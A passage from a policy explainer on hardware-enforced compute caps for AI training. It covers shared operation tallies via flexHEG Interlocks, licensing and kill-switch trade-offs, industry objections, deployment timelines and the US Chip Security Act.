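Limiting the size of a run requires a restriction on how chips work together. One approach is to limit how many chips can communicate at high speed, which O'Gara and colleagues discuss as a use for encrypted links between accelerators. A group of 1,000 H100s with no high-speed links to other chips could do only 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in five years at 40% utilisation, so it couldn't complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time, even without an operation counter. But a model partly trained in one group could continue training in another, so the rule also has to cover data that moves between groups.

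James Petrie and Onni Aarne propose counting the operations that went into the data itself, as one application of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. In the version described in *Technical Options*, a security device called an Interlock sits on the route by which data enters and leaves each accelerator. A modified network card could do the job. The Interlock keeps a log with one entry per source, where a source is usually an accelerator that contributed to the data. The procedure is as follows:

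1. The operator switches the accelerator off for long enough to erase its memory.
2. When the accelerator starts again, the Interlock creates a new session ID and sets that session's count to zero. The count then rises as the accelerator works.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another, the Interlock puts its whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any sources it hasn't seen before. If a source is already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

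The separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each accelerator kept only one total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate entries, B's log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A has already recorded its own 2,000, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000.

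Each Interlock would compare the sum of its entries with the limit. If 100,000 accelerators each did 10²¹ operations on the same run, the sum would reach a limit of 10²⁶ and they would have to stop. Using 200,000 accelerators for half as long would produce the same sum. The limit therefore applies to the job and no longer depends on the number of accelerators, so the regulator can choose it without knowing the size of the fleet.

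The shared tally would also restrict inference much less than a separate cap on each chip. 冀 compares training to a dragon boat, in which everyone has to row in time, and inference to a restaurant chain whose branches serve customers independently. Since copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data, their counts would stay separate. Suppose an eight-chip server loaded a model with a recorded history of 9 × 10²⁵ operations. Under a limit of 10²⁶, the server would have 10²⁵ left, enough for about 100 years at 40% utilisation. But a model trained right up to the limit would have no operations left for inference, so the rules would need a separate allowance for it.

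### Data from outside the cluster

The tally is accurate only if the Interlocks also count computation done elsewhere. A saved model could be the result of months of earlier training, but without a record of its history it would look like any other file. *Technical Options* offers two ways to handle data of unknown origin.

An auditor could inspect the data, perhaps by checking a random sample, and sign a statement that people wrote it. The statement would identify the data by its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The Interlock would separately calculate the hash and log it with the amount of data. A matching hash would show that the statement covers the logged data. This could work for a fixed collection of training text, but someone would have to examine new collections as they arrived.

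The alternative is to block accelerators from using the data until an auditor, or a public record such as a blockchain, confirms that the hash has existed for a certain time. *Technical Options* gives the example of a 10²⁶ limit and a three-month delay. A developer who wanted to reach 10²⁷ by repeatedly continuing from a saved model would need ten restarts and at least 30 months. Without the limit, a million H100s at 40% utilisation could do the same work in 29 days. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from working on the same run simultaneously, because chips exchange results constantly during training.

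A chatbot can't operate with a three-month delay, so the Interlocks would have to let small amounts of data through immediately and keep the running total well below the size of a saved model. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form, the same as about 20 million prompts of 6,000 tokens at roughly four bytes per token. A popular service would eventually exceed any safe limit, so it would have to undergo regular audits or erase its accelerators' memory and start new sessions.

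Each accelerator's entry in the log needs 16 bytes for the session ID and 12 for the count, so a million entries would take up about 30 megabytes. That would add about 3% to a one-gigabyte message, but it would be about 30 times the size of a one-megabyte message. Intermediate devices could shorten the log by combining the counts of groups of accelerators.

The accelerator keeps working while it sends a long message, so operations it performs after sending the log could affect the data that follows. The Interlock would therefore add an estimate of these extra operations to the count in advance and stop the message if the accelerator exceeded the estimate. Each count would be slightly too high, but the error wouldn't build up, because the receiving Interlocks keep the highest count for each source and don't add repeated counts together.

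The tally might miss computation spent on messages that an accelerator never sends, such as discarded synthetic training data. The European Commission's guidelines count that computation, so even a perfect shared tally could be lower than the total calculated under those guidelines.

### What the shared tally needs

A lone counter needs a secure total and a way to stop the chip. The shared tally needs both on every accelerator, and an Interlock that no data can bypass. The Interlocks also have to authenticate one another and encrypt their messages so that nobody can alter a log in transit. They need a reliable source of time to enforce the delays. Different manufacturers would have to use the same log format, and an accelerator without an Interlock would count as a source of outside data.

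The scheme also needs institutions. Developers could report the size of their runs without this hardware, but a company with its own data centre could claim that 80% of its work was inference when the whole site was training one model. An Interlock would reveal the false claim only if the chips that did the work had one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore calls for registers of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. An international body would oversee production, track older chips without the hardware, and decide which new chips needed it. Intelligence agencies would look for diverted chips and secret data centres.

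Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power. They expect this to be tolerable because the most powerful models, which probably pose the greatest risks, need far more. That is reasonable for frontier models, but it will become less reassuring for any given dangerous capability as developers find ways to reach it with fewer operations.

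## Who supports such caps, who objects, and how close are they to use?

Many supporters of compute caps want governments to be able to stop the largest AI training runs. Nvidia, whose chips would contain many of the caps, opposes built-in controls that could switch its chips off. The US Congress is close to passing a chip security law meant to detect smuggled chips, but the law wouldn't limit what a chip computes.

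### The people who want a pause button

The 2025 paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the most ambitious case for caps, calling for a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop anyone from training a model above an agreed number of operations. Ananthi Al Ramiah wrote it with seven others, including Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. They cite a forecast that leading developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027–2028.

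Ramiah and colleagues don't want a pause to depend on tests of a model's abilities, because a test can miss a danger nobody has thought of. A limit on operations also takes effect before the dangerous model exists. They compare it to payroll tax, which employers withhold before employees receive the money, whereas an audit tries to recover the tax afterwards. The comparison suits AI because a fine can't undo the release of a model that others have already copied.

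Some supporters of such caps prefer counting operations to restricting the connections between chips, another popular idea. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it previously needed, so slow connections are becoming a weaker obstacle. A count of operations doesn't depend on how quickly the chips communicate.

Ramiah and colleagues don't treat caps as sufficient. They also want registers of chips, inspections and new legal powers, and they concede that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under a cap. They don't assume that governments are willing to cooperate. This uncertainty is a large gap in the plan, because if one major chip-owning country rejected a pause, the pause would mostly slow down that country's rivals.

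### Flexible rules and the case for restraint

The flexHEG researchers, including James Petrie and Onni Aarne, want a secure processor that can enforce whatever rules governments later agree on, rather than one permanent limit built into every chip. Several governments would have to approve each change. A limit chosen today would soon be out of date, and a country would have little reason to buy chips whose rules a rival could change on its own.

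A processor that can enforce many rules is harder to check for mistakes than one that compares a total with a limit, and governments that have to agree on every change may react slowly. But if they can't agree, the old rules stay in force and the chips keep running, whereas under a licensing scheme, disagreement among the people who sign licences could stop the chips.

Lennart Heim, who studies the use of compute in AI regulation, urges restraint about on-chip mechanisms. Cloud companies may be able to do part of the same work without new hardware. According to Ansari, Heim and colleagues rate it as "highly feasible" to use data these companies already collect for billing and fraud detection, such as how many chips a customer rents and for how long. Software trained on data-centre measurements has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

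Each cloud company sees only its own customers, and no cloud company keeps records on a developer that uses a private data centre. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. Despite these limits, a government that wants to monitor cooperative companies could start with cloud records now. The case for a cap is stronger for chips that no trusted company controls, especially smuggled ones.

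### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

David Reber Jr. set out Nvidia's position in an August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*: "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." He objects to built-in controls that could disable chips remotely without the user's knowledge and consent. He lists places where people depend on Nvidia's chips, including medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

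NVIDIA mainly argues that a kill switch creates a single point of failure that both attackers and governments could exploit. The company rejects the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional and the phone's owner controls them.

The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies each held half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authorisation could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could block the government's access and still encrypt their calls. Demand for the chip was also low, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

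A compute cap would share some of Clipper's problems. The hardware would serve someone other than its owner, and a flaw in the circuit could be impossible to fix after the chip is sold. But Clipper's keys gave access to private conversations, while a licence issuer's key only signs permissions and can't decrypt anything. Someone who stole the issuer's key could let capped chips run for longer, which would weaken the regulation but wouldn't harm the chips' owners. Someone who stole the key to a remote kill switch could do more harm, by shutting down every chip that obeyed it.

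Nvidia's objection is therefore stronger against some designs than others. It hardly applies to a lifetime cap, which nobody can trigger remotely. Under offline licensing, the issuer can stop a chip by not renewing its licence. The owner would know about this in advance, so the complaint about secrecy wouldn't apply, but the complaint about a single point of failure would.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in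 writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine.

That dispute was about finding chips, which is a different engineering problem from counting their operations. It is a reason for some caution about the industry's public doubts, but it isn't evidence that a secure operation counter would be easy to build.

Nvidia is more willing to monitor chips than to disable them. On November 30, 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software can track processors for US government audits. A purely local cap would give outsiders less information than this software does.

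### What would an issuer learn?

A lifetime cap needs to reveal only how much allowance is left, and only to the chip's owner. A second-hand buyer would probably want to see that figure too, but it wouldn't show what the chip had computed.

Licences reveal more, because the owner has to request them. Each request includes a chip's identity, and the timing of the requests can show how hard the chip is working. If a company trains a model on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and each licence allows 10²⁰ operations, every chip will need a new licence after about 2.9 days. The issuer could infer from ten rounds of matching requests that the company had done about 10²⁵ operations in 29 days, probably on one large job. Competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would want that information.

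The unit counted affects how much the timing of requests reveals. Clock cycles are a crude unit, but they have the advantage that a request for more shows only that the chip was switched on.

The issuer could also send every registered chip a new licence each month, whether or not the owner needed it. If each new allowance replaced the old one, nobody could save up unused operations, and the issuer wouldn't need proof that earlier licences had been used up. The issuer would still know which chips were registered, but it couldn't learn anything about their work from the timing of the licences.

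The circuit can't stop an issuer from demanding more information from a chip's owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chips produce signed "receipts" summarising their calculations, which inspectors could check periodically or in real time. Under other proposals, owners would have to provide records of recent training runs to get a renewal. Once a company's chips depend on renewals, it may have little choice but to agree, so its privacy depends on the rules that bind the issuer.

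### The power to switch chips off

Ramiah and colleagues see the ability to refuse a licence as one of the scheme's main benefits. The issuer could refuse if somebody moved a chip to a prohibited country or if its owner became subject to new export controls. Otherwise, renewals could be automatic.

The same power could be used in a trade dispute or against a company that had offended the government. The issuer could stop the chips by doing nothing, so it wouldn't have to order a shutdown or explain one. An accident could have the same effect. If the issuer's computers failed while 100,000 H100s were at random points in Petrie's example licences, half would stop within about three days and the rest within 6.3 days, unless their owners had spare licences.

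Requiring several signatures is the most obvious safeguard, but the number matters. If a licence needs m signatures from a group of n signatories, then

signatories needed to block a licence = n − m + 1

Petrie suggests requiring two signatures out of three, so it takes two signatories to grant a licence and two to block it. A thief would need two keys to forge a licence. Requiring all three signatures would make forgery harder, but any one signatory could then shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only one would prevent that, but a single careless or corrupt signatory could license everything.

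Signatories also have to be independent of one another. Clipper split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, which did little to reassure anyone who distrusted that government. For an international cap, the signatories would have to include governments with different interests. Even then, a group of allies large enough to block licences could use that power against everyone else.

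Another safeguard is to publish the design. Ramiah and colleagues want open designs for both the secure processor and its tamper-resistant enclosure, so that every country can look for hidden functions. This would improve on Clipper, whose encryption method was secret. But the factory might not follow the published design, so buyers would also need a way to check the finished chips.

The chip could also allow a minimum rate of operations that no issuer could revoke. An H100 without a licence might continue at 5% of its dense peak. That would allow about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations a month, enough for roughly 900 million tokens from a model with 70 billion weights, so a small organisation could keep an essential service going. But 100,000 such chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months, so the minimum would weaken a pause unless large owners got a lower one.

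### How long would it take?

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four feasibility ratings. This corresponds to levels 2–3 on a nine-level technology readiness scale. The ratings are based on published work, and on the more cautious assessment where sources disagree, so a manufacturer could have made more progress privately.

Forzani's kill-switch circuit is close to a prototype, but a working cap would also need a secure meter and a running total that isn't lost when the power is cut.

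Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the full mechanism. Another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If the companies began in January 2027, caps would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If the computation used to train leading models kept doubling every six months, it would grow about 2,000-fold by mid-2032, so a limit chosen now could be badly out of date before most chips could enforce it.

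*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* estimates that offline licensing, a weaker version of such caps, could be ready within a year as a firmware update to existing chips, but rates its resistance to tampering as low. It rates tamper-proof operation caps as highly resistant but estimates that they need several years of research. Only offline licensing could therefore be ready before the dangers forecast for 2027–2028, and a determined government could defeat it more easily than the tamper-proof caps.

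Ansari thinks "tamper-proof" is the wrong standard. A better model would be nuclear inspection, which aims to make cheating visible. This seems more achievable than a chip that can resist any government without supervision, but it requires inspectors.

Waiting also has a downside, because hardware rules are easier to introduce while a few companies make nearly all of the advanced chips. Ansari argues that this period may last only about as long as the development work. If production spreads to more countries before such rules are in place, buyers who dislike caps will have more places to get chips without them.

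### What the Chip Security Act would require

The legislation closest to these proposals is the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025. It is meant to prevent the smuggling of advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

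On June 28, 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text in Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre AI chips. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. Commerce could choose among several methods:

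- regular inspections or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company that it can account for its chips
- a location check in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
- any other method that gives significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

An operation counter wouldn't satisfy this requirement by itself, because a total of 10²¹ operations doesn't show where the chip performed them.

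The amendment also avoids the kind of control that Nvidia opposes. It says that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. A cap that halted or slowed the chip would be such a mechanism. The wording doesn't ban these controls, but it would be a weak basis for imposing them. The section also wouldn't apply to chips in the United States, so it couldn't limit American developers' domestic training runs.

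Some of its other provisions could help a future cap. Commerce would have to study stronger mechanisms within two years, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, and could later require some of them. It could also record each exported chip's location and user, which would help a regulator count the chips in a capped fleet.

The record is optional. Rehman (2026) considers this a mistake in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, because the record could help verify a future treaty. Rehman supports a pause in AI development and has no legal training, but bases the criticisms on the bill's published wording. For example, "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so smugglers might have time to prepare. The original bill gave Commerce 180 days to require security mechanisms, and the committee's version extended that to a year.

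The June amendment weakened the committee's version further. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location or status the mechanism couldn't confirm, but under the June text the rule only "may include" one.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost the government only $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten extra employees at the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. A licensing scheme for caps would cost much more, because someone would have to run a secure signing service around the clock for as long as the chips were in use.

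On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed adding stricter chip controls to the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. The package combines the Chip Security Act with an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China and restrictions on chipmaking equipment. As of December 4, Congress hadn't released the final text, so the wording could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

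Beijing had already objected to the US chip curbs in July, calling them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A cap that needed regular licences from Washington would give China a stronger reason to object and to buy chips elsewhere.

The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws set thresholds for training compute, but they don't require chips to measure it. Some treaty proposals call for operation caps or other hardware checks, but Ansari describes international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiations, and most of the hardware they depend on doesn't exist yet.
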